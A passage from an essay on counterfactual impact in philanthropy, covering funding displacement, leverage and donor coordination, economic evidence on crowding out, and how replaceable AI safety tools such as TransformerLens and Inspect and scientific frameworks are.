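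Those figures are averages over two very different outcomes. In Togo, there is a 65% chance that the grant achieved only $140,000 worth of good and a 35% chance that it achieved the full $1 million. GiveWell rated the programme as about 30 times as good as giving people cash in Sokoto, and 11 times as good in Togo. Displacement alone would have lowered the multiple from 30 to about 16, so other differences between the two places must explain the rest.

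When a reader asked why the figure was 20% rather than 5% or 80%, a staff member replied that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell publishes ranges around them and has occasionally checked what happened to programmes it turned down.

For a research tool, it is easy to count φ or the replacement rate twice. The replacement rate covers the chance that another team builds a substitute, while φ covers the chance that another funder pays the same team to build the same tool. The earlier tool was worth about $900,000 of direct research when groups with a quarter of the field's spending used it, and that figure already allows for a substitute. Suppose the tool cost $200,000 to build, and there was an even chance that another funder would have paid for it and so had $200,000 less for direct research. The grant's net effect is then $900,000 − 0.5 × ($900,000 − $200,000), or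 $550,000.

### Grants that attract money

Leverage is the opposite of funging. Suppose AMF's $1 million prompts the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. AMF then gets credit for $1.4 million of nets, less the $200,000 of good that the Gates money would have done elsewhere, which leaves $1.2 million. The formula still works with a negative φ, here −0.4.

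It is easy to forget to subtract what the other funder would otherwise have achieved with its money. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. In 2011 GiveWell would have counted both parties' costs, giving $10 per life saved. Its later method discounted the government's costs by half, because the government would have spent the money half as well, giving $7.50. Since late 2017 GiveWell has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the 250 lives, which gives 750 lives at about $6.67 each.

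The change made charities that attract other people's money look better. Compared with counting all costs equally, it doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity, because governments and drug companies bear about 60% of the cost of its programmes. It cut the estimate for AMF by a fifth.

Attracting money can also do harm. Suppose a donor offers to match gifts to a charity, and the offer draws in $1 million that people would have given to another cause one and a half times as good. The donor's $1 million then achieves only half its apparent value. If the other cause is more than twice as good, the donor does harm overall.

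| Case | φ | v | Net effect of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, with DFID as the alternative | 0.5 | 0.5 | $750,000 |
| Malaria medicine in Sokoto | 0.2 | 0.14 | $828,000 |
| Malaria medicine in Togo | 0.65 | 0.14 | $441,000 |
| Bednets, with Gates money attracted | −0.4 | 0.5 | $1.2 million |
| Matching offer that draws money from a better cause | −1 | 1.5 | $500,000 |

All these figures describe the short run. GiveWell pointed out that a government may take over a new programme after a philanthropist shows that it works, and that GiveWell's own model leaves this out because it is so hard to estimate. A first grant to an unproven software library may matter mainly because it shows that the library works and so leads another funder to take it over.

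### Waiting for somebody else to pay

If funders know that they displace one another, each has a reason to wait for the others to fund a project. Suppose a testbed costs $1 million, and Alice and Bob have $1 million each. Both value the testbed at 10. Each values their own second choice at 6 and the other's second choice at 2. If Alice pays for the testbed, Bob funds his second choice, and Alice values the result at 12. If Bob pays for it, Alice funds her second choice and values the result at 16. If neither pays for it, both fund their second choices, and Alice values the result at 8.

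Alice and Bob therefore each want the other to pay, but each would pay if the other certainly wouldn't. Suppose they can't talk, and that if both offer, they split the cost, an outcome worth 14 to each. If Bob offers two times in three, Alice does equally well by offering or waiting, and the same is true with their roles reversed. If both offer that often, then one time in nine neither offers, and the testbed they both like best goes unfunded.

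Waiting also reduces the speed-up. If the two funders wait three months for each other before one of them pays, the tool in the earlier example loses about 0.6 of its 4.4 months.

The problem arises because the two funders have different second choices. If both valued the same second project at 6, the total would be 16 whoever paid for the testbed, and neither would have a reason to wait. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's account of the problem, suggested that donors with similar values should pool their information and choose the second project together.

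GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a case from 2014, when a donor told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that season, while the donor would have supported a total of up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell kept to its target and took the planned gift into account, it would steer $1 million less to SCI, and the gift would add nothing to SCI's total. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. Telling GiveWell about the gift would therefore have raised φ in the formula from 0 to 1.

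GiveWell settled on $6.8 million, halfway between the two results, and the donor agreed. GiveWell compromised because using the donor's information fully would have punished the donor for sharing it, while ignoring it would have been unfair to GiveWell's other readers. GiveWell admitted that it was improvising. A reader proposed weighting each side's preferred total by the money that side controlled, which would have left the donor with an increase of only about $220,000.

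GiveWell relied on timing for donors it could not talk to individually. The foundation Good Ventures, which was giving more than all the individual donors combined, set and announced its grants before most people donated in December. GiveWell also decided not to publish running totals, and would post a notice only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three rules for a large funder among many small ones:

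- **Funging:** wait until everyone else has given, then fill whatever gap remains. Every good project gets its money, but small donors learn that their gifts only save the large funder money.
- **Matching:** give a dollar for each dollar that others give. Small donors have more reason to give, but their preferences then decide how much the large funder spends and on what.
- **Splitting:** commit to a fixed share of the gap in advance, and keep to it whatever others do.

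Good Ventures chose to split the funding. GiveWell recommended that it fund all $24.9 million of the grants GiveWell considered essential and half of a wider list, for a total of about $44.4 million.

According to Open Philanthropy's (2016) published notes of a discussion with the economist S. Nageeb Ali, he hadn't encountered the idea of splitting before but thought it defensible because it needs no negotiation with each donor. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* is more critical. It argues that a fair share for a funder so much larger than the rest would be more than 80%, and questions why GiveWell should guard against donors holding back when they hadn't yet started to.

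*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) makes a more technical objection. If the unfilled part of a gap carries over, a small donor's dollar this year makes next year's gap a dollar smaller, so a large funder that pays half of each year's gap gives 50 cents less next year, 25 cents less the year after, and so on. If the gap never closed or lapsed, the large funder would eventually save nearly the whole dollar.

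Good Ventures dropped the rule in 2016 and began giving GiveWell's top charities a set budget. A comment on *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, written from the large funder's side, explains later decisions by the values of v. The funder paid in full for projects much better than its marginal grant. For closer cases, it guessed that paying in full would do more harm by pushing small donors' money into worse uses than good by slightly improving its own spending.

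### How much crowding out economists have found

GiveWell's φ is a judgement about a single grant. Economists have tried to measure displacement in aggregate, mostly by asking whether companies, charities and states spend less on research when a national government spends more.

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of studies on whether public R&D money displaces private money. Of 33 sets of results, 11 showed displacement on balance. It was more common in results for firms or parts of firms (9 of 19) than in those for whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

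The review gives several results in dollars, which convert directly into values of φ.

| What the study examined | Change in private research spending per extra public dollar | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 81 listed American firms, with small-business research grants in the early 1990s | falls by about $1 | about 1 |
| American industries, comparing changes over time | falls by 8 cents | 0.08 |
| Energy research, from interviews with managers at 25 firms | rises by 6 cents | −0.06 |
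| The American economy, 1949 to 1981 | rises by 27 cents | −0.27 |
| American industries, using a model of market structure and technology | rises by 7 to 74 cents | −0.07 to −0.74 |

David and colleagues declined to average such results because the studies cover different programmes, periods and countries. They had two reasons to think the studies of industries and countries underestimate displacement. First, a promising technology attracts both public and private money, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other. Second, public money can raise prices. Goolsbee found that American government research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, so private budgets may grow without paying for any more research. A small field with few trained people, such as AI safety, could easily have the same problem, though this is an inference from the American evidence.

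Comparisons between firms have a similar weakness, because agencies tend to give contracts to firms that already do a lot of research. Lichtenberg found a mostly positive link between public and private spending across firms, but the link became negative after allowing for permanent differences between them.

The strongest evidence of displacement, in the first row of the table, comes from Wallsten, who tried to correct for how agencies choose winners. But the study covers only listed companies, which usually have other sources of money. In a study of Norwegian electronics firms, the government paid half the cost of a project, and firms took the other half from their normal research budgets. The firms' own spending did not change at first, but in the longer run their research rose permanently.

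Displacement is not always a loss. American semiconductor firms spent less of their own money on research after joining a government-backed consortium, and economists who studied them suggested this was because the firms no longer needed to duplicate each other's work.

Diamond (1999), in *Does Federal Funding “Crowd In” Private Funding of Science?*, examined what would happen if the American government cut its science budget. Diamond's preliminary estimate was that past federal funding had not crowded out private funding. If so, private funders could not be expected to make up for a cut. David and colleagues describe an earlier paper in which Diamond found that industry's spending on basic research rose almost in proportion to federal spending between 1953 and 1969. They warn that the business cycle and general budget policy could have affected both.

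The interviews about energy research suggest that company funding responds more to federal cuts than to federal increases. Each extra federal dollar brought in 6 cents of company money, while each dollar cut reduced company funding by 44 cents over three years.

Universities are a closer comparison for AI safety because charities fund research there alongside governments. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, followed 3,460 university fields, roughly equivalent to departments, at 266 American institutions from 2010 to 2014. They used earlier funding levels to help separate the effect of federal money from other influences. When a field's federal funding rose by 1%, its nonprofit funding rose by 0.411%, state and local funding by 0.217% and industry funding by 0.468%.

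These percentages are small in dollar terms, because federal money pays for 63% of university research and the other three sources pay for 5% to 6% each. An extra federal dollar is associated with roughly ten cents from the three combined. Lanahan and colleagues don't claim that the federal money caused the other funding, and one of their standard statistical checks failed for all three sources.

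More recent studies of company research have found stimulation more often than displacement. But a φ near zero for governments and companies is weak evidence about two philanthropic funders reading the same application. A company chooses research for its own profit, so a public grant to the field may not change its plans much. Two funders with the same aims and the same list of candidates are more likely to displace each other.

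### Who pays for AI safety's shared tools

Several kinds of funder pay for tools and testbeds in AI safety. Coefficient Giving invited proposals for testbeds in its 2025 call. Anthropic paid for the development of Petri and its circuit-tracing software before releasing them. Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund also make grants in the field, and one team can apply to several of them. One funder's grant could therefore displace another's, but documented cases are harder to find.

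The best-documented case concerns Inspect Evals, an open collection of more than 90 tests for AI systems. Government testers in Britain and the United States use it, as does METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Arcadia Impact, which maintains the collection, had worked under contract to the UK AI Security Institute since January 2025. That autumn it asked for funding to double its staff from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3. Because of budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT, the institute's contract for September to November came to £53,000, enough for 1.2 full-time equivalents.

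Arcadia Impact then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a site where regrantors choose projects to fund with other people's money. The grant would bring the three-month budget to £90,000 and the staff to about 3. Without it, Arcadia Impact expected either to stop most bug fixes and reviews or to cut back on management. Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, supplied the last $20,000.

The private money replaced almost exactly the amount the institute had declined to pay. If the institute had agreed to the larger contract, the regrantors would presumably have had $50,000 for other projects, so φ for that part of the institute's money was close to 1. This is more replacement than the studies of government research would suggest, but it is a single small grant to a project that already had many satisfied users.

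The private grants can't have caused the institute's decision, which came first. We can only guess whether they will affect later decisions. Marius Hobbhahn, who gave $10,000, wrote that a large funder should support the project with hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over. If a large funder sees that small ones will step in, it has a reason to wait, as Alice and Bob do. The regrantors reduced that risk by saying publicly that their money was temporary.

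The effect of company releases on grants is also conjecture. When Anthropic publishes a free tool, grant-makers may decide not to pay for a similar one. When it transfers the tool to a nonprofit, as it did with Petri, the same grant-makers may end up paying for maintenance. Documenting either effect would require a grant-maker's account of a decision it changed because of the release or transfer.

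The value of v is a little easier to judge, because some funders explain how they choose their marginal grants. Coefficient Giving uses a single bar, moving money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each. In its global health example, grants at the bar buy a year of healthy life for $50, and those just below it might cost $55 or $60. If a small donor pays for a project at the bar that Coefficient Giving would have funded, the freed money does 83% to 91% as much good, so displacement hardly matters. If the project was five times as good as the bar, v is only about 0.2.

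Displacement most reduces the value of grants to obviously excellent projects, because other funders are likely to pay for them and have nothing comparable to fund with the money they save. Suppose a widely admired testbed is five times as good as a project at the funding bar, and there is an 80% chance that a large funder would have paid for it. If that funder spends the money it saves at the bar, a grant to the testbed does 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8 times, as much good as a grant at the bar. Maintaining an unglamorous library might be only three times as good as a project at the bar, but if there is only a 10% chance that anybody else would pay for it, a grant to it does 2.8 times as much good. A small donor should therefore choose the library, even if they agree that the testbed is the better project.

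## Open tools and their private equivalents inside AI companies

A donor choosing between a testbed and a library can usually guess who else might fund each, but will find it harder to learn whether an AI company already has its own version. If one does, its staff gain little from an open version, and the company could end the open version's lead at any time by releasing its own.

### Garçon and TransformerLens

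Interpretability software is the best-documented case, because Anthropic publicly described its private tool and a former employee then wrote an open one. Researchers in this field typically load a model in a notebook (an interactive coding environment) and attach short functions, called hooks, that read or change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. This is simple while the model fits on one computer. Elhage and colleagues built Anthropic's tool, Garçon, to do the same with larger models. A researcher started a server by giving it a name and the location of a model, connected to it from a notebook, and attached functions to named points inside the model. The functions ran on the server, so someone looking for the ten passages, out of millions, that activated a neuron most strongly could keep a running top ten there without copying all the activations back.

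Garçon was about 1,000 lines of code on top of the software Anthropic already had for running large models. By December 2021 the interpretability team was using it for essentially all its work, even on small models, partly because they didn't have to wait for a model to load when a server was already running.

Nanda, a co-author of Anthropic's description of Garçon, brought Garçon's interface to open models in TransformerLens. The speed-up from TransformerLens for Anthropic's own team was about zero. Anthropic may have gained a little indirectly, by hiring people who had learned on the library or by reading their published work.

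For outsiders, the answer depends on what they would have used instead. Lieberum's *Unseal* (2022) also let researchers save and replace activations, and David Bau's baukit utilities date from the same year. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that ran a month-long interpretability programme in the winter of 2022–23, had built its own library for such experiments. Papers on three more open libraries, pyvene, Penzai and NNsight, followed in 2024. The table applies the 20% saving from the earlier example to each group.

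| Who | What they would have used without TransformerLens | Lead | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interpretability team | Garçon | none | none |
| Redwood Research | its own library | close to none | close to none |
| Outsiders who needed any open library | Unseal or baukit | under a year | under 2.4 months |
| Outsiders who needed a polished library for many models | pyvene, Penzai or NNsight | about two years | about 4.8 months |

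The two-year lead is uncertain because the people who wrote the later libraries already had TransformerLens. Without it, they might have started sooner, or Lieberum might have kept improving Unseal. The 20% is also uncertain because it was taken from elsewhere. Nanda wrote in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, that the library had "significantly increased" the pace of his research, but he gave no figure.

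There is some evidence that TransformerLens did not give researchers faster execution. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment on three models with four of the libraries and found similar running times, although TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model. They attribute the delay to its conversion of every model into a standard format. The same conversion let Nanda search 40 different models for one kind of component with identical code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues advise choosing a library by its usability and features.

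Outsiders could also manage without a library. In an example from the same paper, editing three neurons takes six lines of ordinary code, or three with NNsight. A difference that small matters only to people who make such edits all day, as interpretability researchers do.

Even so, newcomers kept finding the tools inadequate. In May 2023, after TransformerLens was available, someone who had just joined an interpretability hackathon released *nice hooks* (2023), another interpretability library, because the existing tools seemed so bad. Either they hadn't come across TransformerLens or it didn't do what they needed.

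If the outsiders who gained 4.8 months account for 40% of the spending in a field that spends $10 million a year, the library contributed the equivalent of $1.6 million of direct research, compared with $4 million if everybody had gained that much.

### A design without the code

Anthropic published Garçon's design but did not release the code, which would have been of limited use to outsiders because it was closely tied to Anthropic's models and infrastructure. Elhage and colleagues thought the tool's specific details were less valuable than the way of working it made possible, and offered to advise other labs that wanted to build something similar.

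The published description of Garçon probably mattered little to TransformerLens, since Nanda already knew the tool from working at Anthropic. For everyone else, a team's daily reliance on Garçon was evidence that such a tool was worth building. Whether the description hastened Unseal or baukit is unknown, but it gave later developers something to improve on. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name Garçon as one of the two earlier systems most similar to NNsight, and note that each user needed a separate copy of the model because users could run arbitrary code on the server. They designed NNsight so that many people could safely share one copy.

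If the description did help, it made every later open library, including TransformerLens, more replaceable. Staff moves matter too. Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, which gave outsiders an open library. Nanda later joined Google DeepMind, as did Lieberum, so two of the people best placed to write open tools in 2022 were soon working for a company.

### Evaluation frameworks

An evaluation framework is software that runs a model through a set of tests, gives it tools and a sandbox (a sealed-off computer to work in), and scores the results. At least three groups once maintained their own. METR had Vivaria, the UK AI Security Institute had Inspect, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had a private one.

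Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo replaced its own testing framework with Inspect. Apollo had run tens of thousands of test samples on its framework over about a year, then tried Inspect for three months. Inspect could handle Apollo's existing tests, and Apollo expected Inspect's developers to add features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes and tools for tests that look at a model's internals. In earlier collaborations, Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests to a partner's software. It also came to trust Inspect's developers, who often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

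Switching to Inspect also had drawbacks. Apollo thought converting its old tests might take weeks and would turn up new bugs. A general framework would be more complicated than one made for a single team, and its maintainers might have other priorities. Apollo also gave up control over design. It had built its own framework around type safety, which catches certain programming errors early, but Inspect didn't prioritise this.

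If the new features would have taken one engineer four months to build and the conversion took one month, Apollo saved three months of that engineer's time. Its results would arrive three months earlier only if everything else was waiting on that engineer's work.

Apollo's switch to Inspect also gives an approximate date when a substitute became available, which is rarely known. Without its own framework, Apollo could have moved to Inspect once Inspect was good enough. The private framework's lead therefore lasted about as long as Apollo relied on it, roughly a year, and a 20% saving over that year comes to 2.4 months. This assumes that Inspect would have improved just as fast without Apollo's requests.

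METR has also moved from its own framework to Inspect. According to METR's *Vivaria*, the old framework still works and remains open, but METR is adding fewer new features to it and recommends Inspect for new projects.

Building the two frameworks that were later abandoned was not a complete waste. Nobody knew beforehand which one would last, Apollo's narrow design suited its own work, and METR's included a web interface for commenting on each step an AI agent took. But the three teams were at least partly duplicating work on common problems, such as secure sandboxing, that need solving only once. This duplication was less wasteful than the patent races described earlier, because any of the three could adopt another's framework without losing its reward, and two did.

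With a shared framework, much of the duplicated work moved from writing software to checking it. Arcadia Impact asked users of Inspect Evals, the collection of tests that runs on Inspect, about their problems. Some didn't trust the tests and did their own quality checks, which Arcadia said wasted time and duplicated effort. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that organisations also waste computing power by separately reproducing the same results, and propose a shared database of trusted results.

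But they also see a danger in everyone using one collection, because a mistake in it spreads to everyone and people may neglect abilities that it doesn't test. Separate frameworks offered some protection against this, as different methods do in a research portfolio.

### When a company releases its own version

Anthropic had been building automated auditing agents for about a year before it released Petri in October 2025. It had already used them on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in a joint exercise with OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute had also worked with an early copy of Petri.

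Suppose an independent group had published a similar tool in January 2025 and expected a lead of 22 months, as in the earlier example. Petri's release would have cut the lead to nine months and the speed-up from 4.4 months to 1.8. The group would have been right about its outside competitors but missed a nearly finished substitute that needed only a decision to release it.

Anthropic followed Petri with Bloom in December 2025. Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, while Bloom measures how often and how severely one behaviour, specified by a researcher, occurs in automatically generated scenarios (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025). Anthropic said it wanted a faster way to produce evaluations. They take a long time to develop and go out of date when they leak into the training data of new models or when models outgrow them, so an evaluation can lose its value before anybody writes a substitute.

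Anthropic developed its circuit-tracing method for its own research, but the open library for it, released in May 2025, is not a private tool made public. It works on open models such as Google's Gemma, and two participants in a fellowship programme that Anthropic runs wrote it with Decode Research, an outside group. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that outsiders could already do this kind of analysis, but only with complex tools scattered over several libraries. The library's speed-up is therefore its gain over those tools.

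The circuit-tracing library also relied on another company's release to analyse Gemma models. It used components from Gemma Scope, a project in which Google DeepMind trained more readable stand-ins for parts of those models. The Decoder reported that Petri's developers similarly built on Inspect. Each release makes the next tool easier for everyone to build, including rivals, so it can raise replacement rates for tools well beyond the one it replaces.

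Outsiders have little information about private tools to use in their estimates. Nanda wrote that companies often have great internal infrastructure but rarely release it. People outside Anthropic know about Garçon because Anthropic chose to describe it. An attentive reader could have guessed from the reports Anthropic published with its models that something like Petri existed, but most independent developers did not have a copy, unlike the UK institute's staff.

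A developer can at least estimate the probability that some company has an equivalent tool. Suppose the developer puts it at 50% and thinks such a company would release its tool at a rate of 1 a year. Other substitutes appear at the usual rate of 0.5 a year. If the private tool exists, the rates add up to 1.5 and the expected lead over a five-year horizon is eight months. If it doesn't, the lead is 22 months. The average is 15 months, which gives a speed-up of 3, compared with 4.4 for a developer who ignores the possibility of a private tool.

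A company's tool may not fully replace an independent one, however. When Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, it said that independence from any AI lab would help people see the results as neutral and credible. A government testing Anthropic's models has good reason to prefer software that Anthropic doesn't control. So an independent tool can keep some of its advantage even after a company releases something better.

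### Rebuilding with coding agents

AI agents that write code have made it much cheaper to reproduce an existing program. Jarred Sumner took a year to write the first version of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, in the programming language Zig (Bun, 2026). In May 2026 he used Claude to rewrite the whole program in Rust, producing about a million lines of code. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that the rewrite took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May, and cost $165,000 in model usage.

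Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude that was not yet public. But there is independent evidence that the rewrite works. For *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust files. Anthropic says the agent had been running on the new version since 17 June, about five weeks after the rewrite.

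Sumner's first year of work on Bun and Claude's 11-day rewrite were different jobs, so the thirtyfold difference in time is not a reliable estimate of the speed-up. Sumner had to decide what Bun should do, while Claude had a complete program to copy and tests for checking the copy.

The stable release also took much longer than the code. Sumner announced it for 7 July, and Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the later postponements. The last came on 17 August, 95 days after the rewrite, when the release was promised for the next day. If Claude had done the rewrite instantly, it would have saved 11 of at least 106 days, or about a tenth. Some of the delay had other causes, since Bun's developers said that the new version also fixed more than 3,000 issues. The wait may also have been worthwhile, given the benchmark result in the title of Four Signals' *Bun 1.4's Rust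 rewrite cuts script startup time from 10.5ms to 4.2ms* (2026).

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disputed the claim, which he attributed to Bun's developers, that the tests made the million lines of code safe even though no human had reviewed them. He asked why such good tests had missed the bugs in the Zig version, according to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Kelley is hardly neutral about a project that had just abandoned Zig, and Rust does rule out some of those bugs automatically. But his question still applies to any rebuilt research tool whose tests are the main reason to trust it.

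Interpretability already has an example in *IRTK*, an open library inspired by TransformerLens, with more than 170 modules and 4,000 tests. One module covers causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, for which Nanda had earlier found no open software. IRTK's developer describes it as "initially vibe-coded by Opus, so YMMV", meaning that Claude Opus wrote the first version without close human review and that users' results may vary. A researcher who got a surprising result from IRTK would want to check it with another library before publishing.

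It helps to divide the wait for a substitute into the time until somebody decides to build one and the time it takes to build. Suppose the 22-month lead consists of 12 months before anyone decides and 10 months of building. If agents make the building ten times as fast, the lead falls to 13 months and the speed-up falls from 4.4 months to 2.6. If a rival had already decided to build one when the tool came out, the lead falls from ten months to one, and the speed-up from two months to six days. Agents therefore shorten leads by the largest proportion for tools that people already know they want.

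Coding agents also reduce the time a tool saves. A researcher who can ask an agent to write the hooks for an experiment has less need for a library that makes hooks easy to write. If the saving in the example falls from 20% to 10% and the lead falls to 13 months, the speed-up is only 1.3 months.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, discuss a version of this worry for AI applications in general. Automation might make an early investment trivially easy to replicate once costs have fallen, and companies might soon have built the same thing anyway. They think the investment can still be worthwhile, because the market may take a year or two to catch up and even a short lead can be vital at a crucial time. They suggest choosing work that will be slow to automate or that the market rewards poorly, and prefer high-quality datasets to software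 written around a particular model, which the next model may make useless.

### What stays expensive

For some tools, writing the code was never most of the work. Garçon took about 1,000 lines of code in 2021, before coding agents were available. Its developers had to work out that researchers would want to run their own functions on the server, and decide which results to keep there. An agent can now copy those decisions because Anthropic described them. Agents help much less with tools for which nobody has made such decisions yet.

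Maintenance can even take more work, because code that is easy to produce brings more proposed changes for somebody to check. Lockwood counted 1,277 open change requests from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. A safety tool's small staff already struggles to handle the ordinary load. Arcadia Impact estimated that Inspect Evals needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most requests promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45. Some of the work comes from changes outside Arcadia's control. A new version of one underlying software library stopped some tests from working entirely, and such changes can also alter other tests' results without anyone noticing.

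Abbas and colleagues describe what it takes for users to trust a test copied from a research paper. The copy's results must come within 5% of the original's. They fairly often don't, usually because the original authors didn't publish the exact settings, and then somebody has to find out why. To limit the cost, contributors often check only 10% to 20% of the data or spend at most $100, so they can miss rare errors. People also read the records by hand to make sure that a model failed because the task was hard, not because a tool was broken. Maintainers have to repeat the manual checks whenever the code changes. An agent could do some of this work, but users would then have to decide whether to trust the agent.

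Access to models is the hardest thing for an outsider to rebuild. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied fairly weak models, although much more capable open ones were available. They attribute this to engineering and infrastructure problems as well as a shortage of good models. Loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory, spread over several machines. In response, they built NDIF, a publicly funded service that keeps large open models running and lets many researchers experiment on them at once. A rival service would need its own hardware as well as software, so NDIF probably has a longer lead over potential replacements than any library does.

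The service doesn't cover closed models such as Claude, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think that companies could offer the same kind of access without revealing their secrets. Until they do, an outsider with a perfect copy of Garçon can't use it on the models it was built for. For research on those models, the relevant lead is the time until a company gives outsiders access, and making code easier to write does little to shorten it.

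## Are conceptual frameworks harder to replace than tools?

A coding agent can copy a library within days once somebody has decided what the library should do. A conceptual framework consists almost entirely of such decisions. It identifies a problem, names it and suggests what to look at next. Some people in AI safety therefore think that frameworks are harder to replace than tools, and that a good framework speeds up later results more than a good tool does.

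### Why a framework might have fewer rivals

Part of the argument is about incentives. Companies repair faults in their own products whether or not a charity pays them to. Only a few firms can build a commercially successful language model, and each gains directly if its model stops producing racist text. Theory about how AI systems far more capable than today's might develop their own aims doesn't earn anyone much money yet, and it would apply to every company's systems, so no company could keep the benefit to itself. If this argument is right, theoretical work adds to total safety research, while much of the practical work would have happened anyway.

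That comparison between theory and product repairs is reasonable, but most research tools are not product repairs. Open tools are as free to use as theories, and people may neglect them just as much. Companies also develop theory. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, worked out the theory of superposition, one of the most influential frameworks in interpretability.

The need for a tool is also easier to notice than the need for a concept. Somebody who has written the same clumsy script three times knows what is missing, and so do colleagues with the same problem. That is why TransformerLens soon had several rivals. By contrast, before Claude Shannon published his information theory in 1948, engineers knew that telephone lines were noisy, but few asked whether a noisy line had a maximum rate at which it could carry messages without error.

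Researchers tend to compete on problems whose importance they can see in advance, as Hill and Stein found with proteins. A framework's importance usually depends on what other people later do with it, so there is less to attract rivals beforehand.

### Ideas ahead of their time

In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked which scientific advances had been furthest ahead of their time. He was struck by how much most breakthroughs drew on existing ideas. He wanted answers to account for the pace of progress in each period, since being ten years ahead in the twentieth century may be as impressive as being fifty years ahead in ancient Greece. Wentworth's 2024 request for highly counterfactual discoveries began with four candidates: information theory, special relativity, penicillin and the germ theory of disease.

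Special relativity is a weak example of a framework that was hard to replace. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics, and Einstein later called the theory ripe for discovery in 1905. General relativity is a stronger example. One person answering Ngo had heard a physicist say that without Einstein it would have waited until the 1970s. Another objected that the mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations and lost by days. But Hilbert was working on a problem Einstein had set up. Einstein had proposed the principle behind the theory in 1907, and in 1913, with Marcel Grossmann, had proposed that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Hilbert's work shows that someone else could have finished the theory, but it is little evidence about who else would have started it.

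The round Earth is a more interesting case because it has something like a comparison group. Greek thinkers had worked out by the fourth century BC that the Earth is a sphere, but Chinese scholars had still not adopted the idea when Jesuits brought it to them some two thousand years later. Several people replying to Wentworth couldn't believe that Chinese sailors had failed to notice, but none of them produced a record of sailors noticing. The comparison rests on very few civilisations, though, since most others with ships and astronomers could have heard the idea from the Greeks.

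Rivals usually stop once somebody publishes, so the fact that only one person made a discovery is weak evidence that it was hard to replace. In *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie*, a study of multiple discoveries in economic theory, the economist Jürg Niehans (1992) finds it more telling when people ignore an important discovery for a long time and still nobody repeats it. His example is Richard Cantillon, who in the first half of the eighteenth century traced the prices of all goods back to the land needed to produce them. Niehans thinks the theory could have saved some of the greatest economists from error, but they ignored it and nobody rediscovered it. The neglect that makes Cantillon's theory good evidence of a discovery that was hard to replace also means that it sped up very little.

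### Frameworks that several people found

Calculus and natural selection are both frameworks, and each has two discoverers. Alfred Wallace had the central idea of natural selection, though some people doubt whether he was an adequate substitute for Charles Darwin, since he worked out the theory in less detail and did not connect it with animal breeding.

Energy conservation is a case with more independent discoverers. *The Conservation of Energy* (Bowler and Morus, 2020) recounts the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's 1959 observation that a number of scientists came to the idea more or less independently between the mid-1820s and the mid-1850s. Kuhn attributed this to three things that many Europeans shared: an interest in engines, new ways of turning one natural force into another (a battery, for example, turns chemical action into electricity), and a belief in an underlying unity of nature. Evidently,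 several people can arrive at the same abstract framework if enough of them are thinking about the same machines and experiments.

*Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, expands Kuhn's list of 12 pioneers of energy conservation to 20 and gives more weight to the growing acceptance that heat is a motion of molecules. It also reports that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. The longer list makes the framework look more replaceable, but less so given this contact, because some of the 20 might have made no progress alone.

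Niehans found that theories in economics often recur because hardly anyone read the first version, which might be in Danish, full of mathematics or badly written. In 1854, Hermann Heinrich Gossen published the rule that people get the most from their income when the last coin they spend on each good brings the same satisfaction. His book had no chapters or table of contents, and William Stanley Jevons in 1871 and Léon Walras in 1874 each had to rediscover the rule.

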